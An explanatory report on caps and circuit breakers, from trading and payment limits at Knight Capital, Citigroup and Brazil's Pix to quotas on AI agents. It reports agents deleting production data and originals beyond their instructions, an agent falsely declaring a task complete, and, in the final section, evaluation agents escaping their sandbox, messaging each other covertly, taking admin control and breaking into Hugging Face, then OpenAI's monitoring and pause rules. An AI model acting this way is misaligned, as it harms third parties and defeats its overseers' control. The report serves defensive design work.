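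The stages did not satisfy Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which strongly recommended on 20 April 2026 that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state's AI office has since started an independent review of the pilot's data.

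## Caps on orders and payments

A staged rollout stops protecting anyone once every user has the new version. A cap on orders or payments still limits losses from a fault after that, but how well it works depends on what it counts.

### What each kind of cap lets through

A cap can apply to a single transaction, to a running total that accumulates until somebody resets it, or to the total within a period such as a day. Suppose a company's payment program has access to $50,000 and develops a fault. The table shows how much money leaves the account under each cap.

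| Fault | $1,000 cap on each payment | $5,000 cap on the running total | $5,000 cap per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment of $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 100 payments of $400 within an hour | $40,000 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| One payment of $400 a day for 100 days | $40,000 | $4,800 | $40,000 |

A cap on each payment catches a misplaced decimal point but doesn't stop the program from repeating a payment. A cap on the running total catches both, but it also blocks legitimate payments once the program has used up the allowance, so somebody has to keep resetting it. A daily cap resets itself, but it lets small losses continue day after day. With a daily cap of $5,000, the program could also send $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after. Counting over the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day prevents this.

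### Knight Capital's missing limit

US brokers already had to use such caps when Knight Capital lost control of its trading system on 1 August 2012. The SEC adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule applies to any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold "in the aggregate". The broker must also reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, whether singly or "over a short period of time", and orders that look like duplicates. The rule doesn't set any dollar amounts. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leave the threshold to the broker's business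 judgment, though the broker should be able to show why it chose that figure. The checks must be automatic unless people handle the order entirely by hand, such as when a floor broker takes it by telephone and writes it on a paper ticket.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained Power Peg, an old feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter, in effect a cap on the running total, that stopped it from sending more orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

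In July 2012 Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg so that the firm could take part in an NYSE programme for small investors' orders. It installed the code on its eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so that signal would still start Power Peg on the missed server. The staged installation could hardly have revealed this, because the NYSE programme did not begin until 1 August.

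From 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that named the order program and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for every minute the program ran. The CFTC's figure for the loss is $440 million.

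A cap on the size of each order would not have helped, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. Knight did limit how far an order's price could be from the best price in the market, but that control did not apply to orders that arrived before the open, as these 212 had. A cap on net exposure would have missed most of the problem, because the purchases and sales nearly cancelled out:

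net exposure = $3.50 billion − $3.15 billion = $0.35 billion

gross exposure = $3.50 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion

Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically stop new orders. It had set a gross limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing happened when the account passed it. At that morning's average pace, the account would have reached the limit in about a second. Even a loose firm-wide threshold of $100 million would have stopped the program in about 40 seconds. Knight would then have lost about $7 million, if losses had grown in proportion to the position. These are rough estimates, since the trading was not steady and orders already sent could still have gone through. But they suggest that when losses grow this quickly, the exact value of a limit matters much less than whether reaching it stops trading.

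Detection latency was short once trading began because senior staff saw the account filling up at the open. Most of the 45 minutes was response latency. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers tried to find the cause while the program kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers as well. An automatic stop would have let them look for the cause after trading had halted. Knight had such a stop in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut down when their losses passed a limit.

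Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, found brokers still setting unreasonable capital and credit thresholds.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup had hard blocks and warnings in place on 2 May 2022, when a trader at its London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth almost $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

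The trader checked the order's value, but the field he or she checked depended on a price feed that was not working. The software used −1 in place of the missing index price, so it showed a value of −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered them by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them before trading | 58 | $248 billion |
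| Trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks rejected any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares of one stock. They stopped more than half of the order by value, but they checked each stock separately. With a $2 billion limit per stock, an order covering 349 stocks could reach

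349 × $2 billion = $698 billion

without setting off that block. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days later, but that alone would still allow an order of about $87 billion. Only a cap on the total could reliably stop an order like this one. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, and the FCA concluded that the same cap in London would have cancelled everything.

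The warnings appeared together in one window. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of large financial firms, counted 711 messages in its *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them about hard blocks. The window showed 18 at a time and allowed the trader to dismiss the rest without scrolling down, which the trader did. One message should have warned that the whole order was above $100 million, but because of the missing prices, it said only that the total value could not be found. A second window then showed that about $196 billion remained in the order, and the trader clicked "OK".

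The trading program began selling at 8:56 a.m. The trader had chosen a method that spreads sales over the day to follow the market's usual volume, which accidentally limited the rate of selling. In just under 14 minutes the program sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders it had received. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Selling everything at once would probably have done far more damage.

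Citigroup's automatic controls suspended many of the orders during those minutes, most of them apparently because they were generating messages too quickly. Another control, which suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived, caught only eight orders. Citigroup had loosened that control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

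The people responsible for watching these controls did not stop the trade. The usual monitoring team was on leave. The desk covering for it was busy answering clients who asked why the market was falling, and it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's system filtered out nearly all the alerts, and that team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the order had ended. The trader noticed at 9:07 that a risk screen showed the wrong position, and cancelled the order at 9:10 after several attempts. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

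### Brazil's night-time limit on Pix

Brazil introduced a cap to protect people whom criminals force to make payments, whereas the caps at Knight and Citigroup were meant to catch mistakes. Pix, the instant-payment system run by Brazil's central bank, opened in November 2020 and lets people send money by phone at any hour. This made it useful for lightning kidnappings, in which criminals seize someone briefly and make them hand over money. Finextra's *Brazilian kidnappers take advantage of new PIX payments system* reports that such kidnappings rose 40% in São Paulo in the first half of 2021, and that police blamed Pix.

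Máximo covered the central bank's response for the news agency Agência Brasil in August 2021. Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB nº 142, de 23 de setembro de 2021* (2021) limits the total an individual's account can send to other individuals between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. to 1,000 reais (about $200 at the time). The total includes payments that the customer schedules in the evening to go out before 6 a.m. The same limit applies to older kinds of bank transfer, so a kidnapper cannot get round it by asking for one of those instead.

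Customers can ask for a higher limit, but a request made through the bank's app or website takes at least 24 hours to take effect. Without the delay, a kidnapper could make the victim raise the limit and then send the money. AIER, an American think tank, argues that the delay thwarts lightning kidnappers because they would have to hold their victim for a day. Requests to lower a limit take effect immediately, according to ABCD Jornal's *Limite de transação deixa de existir e horário noturno é flexibilizado*.

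Customers can still make large planned payments at night if they register the recipient's account in advance, such as a landlord's or a relative's. Online registration takes at least 24 hours, so a kidnapper cannot quickly add an accomplice's account. However, the limit applies to each account separately, so a victim with three accounts could lose three times as much.

In January 2023 the central bank stopped requiring a limit on each Pix payment but kept the limits on the total for the day or night. Nunes gives the example of a customer with a limit of 1,000 reais per payment and 3,000 reais per day. The customer previously needed three payments to send the full 3,000 reais and could now send it in one. A kidnapper could have taken 3,000 reais under either rule, so the old limit had inconvenienced customers and did little to protect them.

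It is unclear whether the night limit reduced kidnappings. The São Paulo figure covers the months before the limit, so it explains only why the central bank acted. Comparing the number of kidnappings before and after would not show whether the limit worked, because Pix use was growing so fast. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025) counts 9.4 billion payments in 2021 and 79.8 billion in 2025. A better test would compare changes in night-time and daytime kidnappings, although kidnappers might have responded by moving to the daytime. The central bank kept the night limit when it tightened other rules, as The Paypers' *Brazil's central bank tightens Pix security on new devices* notes, but this shows only that it still considers the limit worthwhile.

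The limit probably rarely affects most customers. In 2025, 71% of Pix payments were for 100 reais or less, and an account could make ten payments of 100 reais to other people in one night.

The central bank has since added caps against fraud. Since November 2024, a phone or computer that the customer has not registered can send at most 200 reais per payment and 1,000 reais per day. This limits how quickly a thief who has stolen a password but not the phone can empty the account. Since September 2025, the settlement system has automatically rejected payments above 15,000 reais from payment firms that the central bank has not authorised, or that connect to the financial network through an outside technology provider. The Brazilian Report says this followed a series of cyberattacks. This cap applies to each payment, so attackers who control such a firm could still send 15 million reais in 1,000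 payments, but that would take longer, and the unusual number of payments might reveal the attack.

### Hard limits and warnings

A warning can stop a payment only if the payer learns something new from it and is free to act on it. It is useless to a kidnapping victim, who knows what is happening and cannot refuse, but it may help someone who has been tricked by a fraudster. Some Brazilian banks show an alert before a customer approves a Pix payment, for instance if other users have often reported the recipient for fraud. A frightened or hurried customer may still go ahead.

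The Citigroup trader was also free to stop and would have wanted to. The warning failed partly because the one important message was missing its number and appeared among hundreds of others. The FCA criticised this design and said that well-designed warnings give traders a chance to pause and review an order. Having to type out the total of $196 billion would have made the mistake harder to miss.

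False alarms are a deeper problem. Suppose a warning appears 500 times a year and only one of those orders is a serious mistake. A trader who dismisses every warning is right 99.8% of the time and soon stops reading them. Something like this may have happened at Citigroup. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a window that correctly warned of a problem with an order's price limits. The trader said such windows appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. The Prudential Regulation Authority also cites an August 2020 internal audit that found nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of warnings were appropriate.

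These cases cannot show how often warnings work, because regulators investigate accidents, not orders that traders corrected after a warning. Citigroup could have measured this by recording how often traders changed or cancelled an order after a warning.

Hard blocks work even when nobody is paying attention, but they have to be set above the largest legitimate transaction. A trading firm that sometimes sells $1 billion of one stock cannot block every order above $50 million, though it can ask for each one to be checked again. This is why soft blocks have lower thresholds than hard blocks. Citigroup had a warning at $50 million and a block at $2 billion for each stock, but only a warning for the order as a whole.

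A hard limit can also stop working without anyone noticing. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders changed the maximum order value in one system about 985 times without the required approval, although only 31 of the changes raised the limit. In January 2021, engineers switched off a check in another system because an earlier system already performed it. A software bug switched off the block on duplicate orders as well. That May, a single client order led the system to send an exchange about 600 orders a second, more than a million in all, before staff cancelled it by hand. The bug had also disabled the block's notifications, so Citigroup's monitoring teams saw nothing wrong.

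## Quotas and spending limits on AI agents

Payments can be capped in money, but an AI agent can also query databases, send email, rent servers and delete files, so a company that wants to limit one must first decide what to count. Most current limits count requests or the amount of text a model processes, because these are easy to measure and largely determine the bill. Such limits work against an agent that does too much of something, but some agents have done most of their damage with a single instruction.

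### Where limits sit today

An agent sends text to a model provider, such as Google or Anthropic, and the model returns instructions to use particular tools. Some companies route those instructions through a gateway, a program that can block them before they reach the tools. Each tool, such as a database or a hosting service, may have its own limits. The account used to pay for all this may also have a spending cap.

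Each of these limits covers only what passes through the point where it is applied. A provider can count tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, but cannot see what the agent's tools are doing. A gateway can count tool requests if the agent has no other way to reach the tool. A limit on a payment account covers all spending from that account but does not prevent other kinds of harm.

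A limit can also be much looser than the customer believes. According to *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026), the Sydney developer Isuru Fonseka thought he had a $250 spending cap with Google. After attackers got his access key, he woke to charges of about 17,000 Australian dollars. Google's systems had automatically moved his account to a higher billing tier because of its history. Another customer's bill reached $10,138 in about 30 minutes after a similar theft. Neither knew that the upgrades had raised their caps to as much as $100,000. Google refunded both.

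Payment accounts can have the same weakness. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent with a prepaid account that charged its owner's card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. The agent spent $1,000 over a weekend, and nothing in that arrangement would have stopped it from spending more.

### The token bucket

The token bucket algorithm is a common way to limit requests. The tokens here are permits, not pieces of text. The bucket holds up to a fixed number of permits, called the burst size, and gains new ones at a steady refill rate. Each request uses one permit, and when the bucket is empty, the system refuses requests or makes them wait.

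most requests possible in t seconds = burst size + refill rate × t

The documentation for qql-go, a small server program, gives the example of a bucket with a refill rate of 10 permits a second and a burst size of 50. If an agent sends 80 requests at once when the bucket is full, the server accepts 50 and refuses 30, returning the time the agent must wait. A second later, it can accept ten more. If the agent keeps sending requests as fast as it can, the server will accept at most 50 + 10 × 60 = 650 in the first minute. Once empty, the bucket takes five seconds without requests to refill.

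The burst size matters because agents work unevenly. A coding agent might open 40 files at once and then send nothing for a minute while the model works out what to change. A strict limit of ten requests in any second would slow it down for no benefit.

However, a token bucket limits only speed. The same bucket would let through 36,050 requests in an hour and nearly as many in the next. An agent stuck in a loop can therefore continue indefinitely at the refill rate unless something else stops it.

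### Requests, tokens, connections and money

In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) added rate limits to the gateway in AgentCore, its product for running agents. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains that agents run up costs in different ways. An agent that keeps retrying a failed call sends many requests, one that reasons at length uses many tokens, and one doing long research may hold a connection open while sending almost nothing. Spending needs a separate limit because a single short request can buy something expensive.

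The table shows four agents over one minute, with invented figures. Suppose the limits are 300 requests, 50,000 tokens, 20 open connections and $500.

| What the agent does | Requests | Tokens | Open connections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retries a failed tool call | **900** | 40,000 | 1 | $1 |
| Reasons over long documents | 6 | **900,000** | 1 | $5 |
| Starts slow searches and waits for them | 60 | 12,000 | **60** | $1 |
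| Rents servers for a year | 1 | 2,000 | 1 | **$20,000** |

Each agent exceeds a different limit and stays within the other three, so a company that left out any one limit would miss one of the problems.

The AgentCore gateway can limit requests, tokens and connections for each caller, tool or target (the model or service that the agent is calling). AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* says that a request must pass every limit that applies to it, and that a limit of zero blocks a caller completely. The gateway identifies callers by the accounts they sign in with, so ten agents share one allowance unless each has its own account. In an example from AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, each caller may send one model up to 300 requests and 50,000 tokens a minute.

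An agent can exceed its token limit because the gateway can't count a reply's tokens until the model has finished it. Suppose an agent sends ten requests at once, each with 2,000 tokens of input. The gateway estimates 20,000 tokens and lets all ten requests through. If each reply is 15,000 tokens, the total comes to 170,000, more than three times the limit. With a cap of two open connections, the gateway would count 34,000 tokens after the first two replies, allow two more requests, and stop the agent at 68,000.

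AWS also warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security. If the limiting service breaks down, the gateway lets requests through. This is sensible for controlling costs, since a fault in the limiter would otherwise stop all work, but it is a poor way to prevent serious harm. A new limit can also take up to 30 seconds to apply, so an operator who noticed an agent deleting data and set its limit to zero might be too late.

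These limits cover periods of a second or a minute. For longer totals, AWS offers separate rules based on what an agent has already done in a session. Such a rule can add up an agent's purchases and refuse even a small one that would exceed the budget. Unlike the rate limits, these rules deny requests by default. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends budgets for each round of an agent's reasoning, each task and each day. It suggests slowing an agent whose use is high and cutting off a session that is clearly out of control.

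### The accounting agent's $50,000 bill

A fault at an unnamed financial-services company shows why a limit on speed may not be enough. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent's formatting tool failed on a corrupted empty value, the agent kept trying to correct the problem. With no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

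The agent averaged a little over 250 calls a minute, so a limit of 300 a minute, as in AWS's example, might never have applied. A limit of 100 a minute would have slowed it down, but at about $3.33 a call it could still have spent $20,000 in an hour. A token limit might have worked better. At 50,000 tokens a minute, the agent could have used 3 million tokens in an hour, which would cost $75 at an assumed price of $25 per million. But if most of the money went on other paid services, that spending would not have counted towards a token limit.

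A ceiling on total spending would have worked in either case. At the average pace, the agent would have reached a $500 ceiling after about 150 calls, in around 36 seconds. Churchill argues that the ceiling has to apply before each call, because a billing alert arrives after the money is spent.

It might not have prevented the disruption to live transactions, because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and 150 attempts may be enough to do damage there. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, and that it stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve. A limit of, say, three failed attempts on the same record would have stopped this agent within seconds, whatever each attempt cost.

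### Damage from a single command

Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posting as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the company's database and its backups with a single call to Railway. Even a limit of one request a day would have allowed that call. A limit at a gateway probably wouldn't have helped either, because the agent used an access token to call Railway directly.

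The scope of that token mattered more than the number of calls. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. But as Abdelwahab explains, the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway already offered tokens restricted to a single project or environment, but it did not make clear during token creation which kind to choose. A token that worked only in the staging environment would have prevented the deletion.

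In September 2026, a developer reported a deletion that falls between the other two cases. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 of the developer's files in 103 seconds. The report is based on a single Reddit post that has since disappeared.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the most detail. The developer had asked the agent to test corrections on copies of the files and leave the originals alone. The agent completed ten of eleven repair tasks without trouble. For the last, it had to rebuild a test area containing 614 Windows folders that were actually pointers to the developer's working files. When the agent cleared the test area, it followed the pointers and deleted the originals. It deleted about 55,550 files, including the roughly 7,300 it was supposed to delete. It also destroyed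 the saved copies in Git, the system that keeps earlier versions of the code. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents.

A Claude Code agent made the deletions with a cleanup script it had written itself, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes plus*. A gateway that counted tool calls could have recorded a single call to run the script, while the computer carried out more than 500 deletions a second.

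A cap on deleted files would have helped if the operating system had enforced it. At its average pace, the script would have reached a cap of 10,000, high enough for the 7,300 files the agent was supposed to remove, in about 19 seconds. Between 2,700 and 10,000 originals would still have been deleted, depending on which files the script reached first. It would be better to count the files before deleting any, just as a cap on the total would have checked Citigroup's whole order before any of it was executed. The count would have come to about 55,550, and the system could have refused the whole job.

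Deletions like these may be more typical of agents than runaway bills. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, classifies 137 incidents in which agents damaged systems, lost money or acted without permission. Its text lists 65 cases of deleted data or code and 19 of financial harm, but its chart shows 69 and 10. Deletions far outnumber cases of financial harm in both, though people may be more willing to talk publicly about a lost database than about a large bill.

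### Limits based on consequences

Limits can also be based on what actions do instead of how many there are. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, rates how harmful an action is separately from how many people, files or services it touches. For example, emailing a password to a thousand people instead of one changes the scale but not the harm in the message. A cap on scale could have caught the script, which deleted a large number of files. The PocketOS agent deleted only one database, so a cap would have needed to account for the database's value.

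*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by whether anyone can reverse them. Moving money is irreversible, and creating further agents is risky because it increases what the first agent can do. Based on actions alone, an unsupervised agent that can only read data ranks as less risky than one that prepares bank transfers for a person to approve with one click. A company could use these classes to allow thousands of searches an hour but only a few transfers, and to delay every deletion.

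Actions that each stay within their own limit can still add up to a large loss. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) proposes counting the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo each action, and keeping one running total for all of a customer's agents. The system refuses any action that would take the total over the budget.

If 40 customer-service agents react to the same false report of a faulty product and each sends a $900 refund, a $1,000 cap on each refund lets all 40 through, for a total of $36,000. A shared budget of $10,000 would stop the refunds after the eleventh. In Mohammadi's experiments, checks on individual actions allowed total risk to reach as much as 48 times the customer's limit. A shared budget kept every run within the limit as long as the amounts charged to it were correct.

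Mohammadi acknowledges that setting the charges correctly is the main unsolved problem. In the PocketOS case, an agent that misunderstood what it was deleting might have declared a loss near zero. Railway's interface could not have corrected the figure, because it treated production and test databases alike. The charge would have to come from someone who knows what the data is worth, such as an owner who labels the database in advance.

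Delayed deletion, such as the 48-hour delay that Railway now uses, avoids much of this difficulty because it protects all data, whatever its value. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups because deleting the PocketOS database had made its backups appear unavailable.

When a customer deletes a volume (a unit of storage), Railway emails the workspace's administrators a link that cancels the deletion, according to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a thread on its support forum. The volume is lost if nobody reads the email in time. The delay before deletion also inconveniences people who meant to delete a volume. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer could not install a new copy of a program because the deleted volume still counted towards a resource limit.

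### What tight quotas cost

A quota that stops a runaway agent can also stop one doing useful work. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, planned to use the largest output limits on its list, but raised them after finding that they cut off successful work by models that reason at length. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), most failed attempts ended when the agent reached a limit in the software running it. An agent's score therefore depends on the limits as well as on the model.

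The average number of tool calls per task is a poor guide to how high a quota should be. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions from a database, with limits of 10 to 50 tool calls per question. On the larger of two question sets, the agent needed about 13 rounds of tool calls on average when the limit was generous. With a limit of 10 calls, it ran out on 118 of 258 questions, and its accuracy was 63.6%. With a limit of 30, it ran out on only 11. Higher limits did not improve accuracy, so a limit of about 30 would have prevented almost no useful work.

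That agent knew its limit from the start and received a warning after using about 80% of it. But agents often manage their budgets badly. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that models often underestimate how much they have used. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents used up a budget of 5 million tokens before finishing. When the researchers let such agents continue past the budget, some, but not all, produced better results.

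One agent in the same study made the opposite mistake. Its file-reading tool returned only the first part of a long file, with a warning that the output had been cut short. The agent ignored the warning and concluded that the file held 49 items, when it held millions. It answered those 49 and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. The limit on the tool's output had protected the agent from too much text but also contributed to its error.

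*BizAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on long business tasks, measured the effect of caps more directly. Each task had a reference solution with a known number of tool calls, about 112 on average. The researchers calculated how many successful runs would have finished within a cap set at some multiple of the reference count for that task.

| Cap on tool calls | Share of runs that succeeded |
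|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| 2 times the reference | 26.7% |
| 1.5 times the reference | 6.7% |
| 1.2 times the reference | 0.7% |

Even the loosest cap removed more than a third of the successes. The researchers applied the caps to runs that had already finished, so the agents had no chance to economise. A cap announced in advance would probably remove fewer successes.

The extra calls were mostly harmless. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, averaged 191 calls, and nearly all of the excess over the reference solutions came from querying databases and reading documents. It took about 27 business actions per task, slightly fewer than the 29 in the reference solutions. A cap on business actions could have been fairly tight without stopping much useful work, while a cap on all calls would mainly have limited how much the agent could check before acting.

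## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when a large group of agents under evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted more than two days, so people had time to stop it, unlike the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database. But OpenAI did not detect what its agents were doing until almost six days after the intrusion ended.

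OpenAI gives the following dates, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 4 July | The agents' own volume of activity causes an outage |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume after repairs |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face |
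| 13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face ends |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI begins wider containment and connects the activity to Hugging Face |

### Warnings before the intrusion

Responders traced the alert of 27 June to the right evaluation and found that the agents were using a shared internal service to leave one another messages, which nobody had intended. OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff let the run continue. The agents' task was to practise hacking, so staff may have dismissed signs of hacking as part of the test.

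OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the May observation and the June alert as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

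On 5 July, responders trying to restore the shared service after the outage discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way to the internet.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) counted about 1,200 that communicated with one another between 8 and 13 July, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these took part in the attack.

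Activity peaked on 11 July and dropped early the next day, when many of the runs ended. METR does not know why they ended. OpenAI's incident responders cannot have stopped them, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion. A preset limit on the length of each run also seems unlikely, because two batches of agents that had started at different times stopped together.

### Detection latency and response latency

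The delay before OpenAI noticed was far longer than the delay before it acted. Counting from the first internal data that agents took from Hugging Face,

detection latency = 11 July, 04:38 to 19 July, 12:03 ≈ 199 hours

response latency = 19 July, 12:03 to 19 July, 17:37 ≈ 5.6 hours

Detection therefore took about 97% of the total. Detection latency rises to 276 hours if counted from when the agents reached the internet.

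Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion itself by the time the alert arrived on 19 July, so an instant off switch at OpenAI, used at that moment, would not have helped it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts through security data picked out the signs of an attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' last action at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. That was about 58 hours after the agents first obtained internal data.

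Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could stop them running. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network.

Agents did compromise OpenAI's own systems during the 5.6-hour response delay, in two ways that a faster response could have prevented. At 14:43 on 19 July, more than two and a half hours after the alert, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the machines underlying the test environment.

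How much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow response depends on which date counts as detection. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were behaving in ways nobody had intended, but did not recognise the danger. If that counts as detection, OpenAI had two weeks' warning of the intrusion and took 22 days from the first alert to begin stopping the runs permanently. The later date seems fairer for the intrusion itself, which had not begun in June. But blaming the whole delay on poor monitoring tools would be misleading, because one of them had raised an alert in time.

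It is also debatable when the response was complete, because an operator can shut down only the systems it knows about. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the evaluation by 20 July, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Heavy traffic as a warning

A throttle on the shared service might have delayed the discovery made on 5 July. Suppose the service fails at 10,000 requests a minute and the agents send 12,000. A throttle set at 8,000 would keep it working, and the agents would get a third less done each minute. But there would be no outage to investigate, so the agents might keep their administrator control for much longer. Investigators had missed that control after the June alert and found it only when they looked into the outage.

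This is a reason not to let a throttle work silently. If it alerted staff whenever it refused many requests, they would learn of the overload without the service having to fail first. OpenAI's network controls now include detection of unusual traffic volumes.

The intrusion itself would have been hard to spot from the volume of activity. According to noze, Hugging Face recorded roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of fewer than three a minute. Even if all of them had happened in one day, the average would have been about 12 a minute. A recorded action may have involved several requests, but a limit like the 300 a minute in Amazon's example would probably not have slowed the attack.

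An unusual type of request, involving accounts and permissions, triggered the alert of 19 July. A monitor that measured only traffic volume could have missed these requests.

### Pausing when responders are unsure or absent

OpenAI mainly changed its response by making pausing the default. On 27 June, the evaluation continued unless somebody decided to stop it. Under the rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If the monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

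A responder who is unsure therefore no longer has to justify stopping. On 27 June, such a rule would probably have led to a pause, because the activity was real and nobody could have shown otherwise. But the rule would have applied only if the alert had counted as severe enough, and staff might have rated suspicious network activity during a hacking test as routine.

The pause itself is now quick. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If OpenAI meets all its targets, the longest a severe problem can continue is

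time until the monitor flags it + 30 minutes to alert staff + 30 minutes to judge + 35 seconds to halt

A one-hour window starting at the alert on 19 July would have ended at 13:03, before the agents read the stored secrets. But the first term in the sum has no upper limit, and in July it was by far the longest.

Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself breaks down, unlike Amazon's rate limiter, which lets requests through when it fails.

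The 30-minute rule still depends on somebody answering the page. OpenAI said in August that it was working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if staff do not respond within a short period. In the longer term, it wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision, which would make the system a full circuit breaker.

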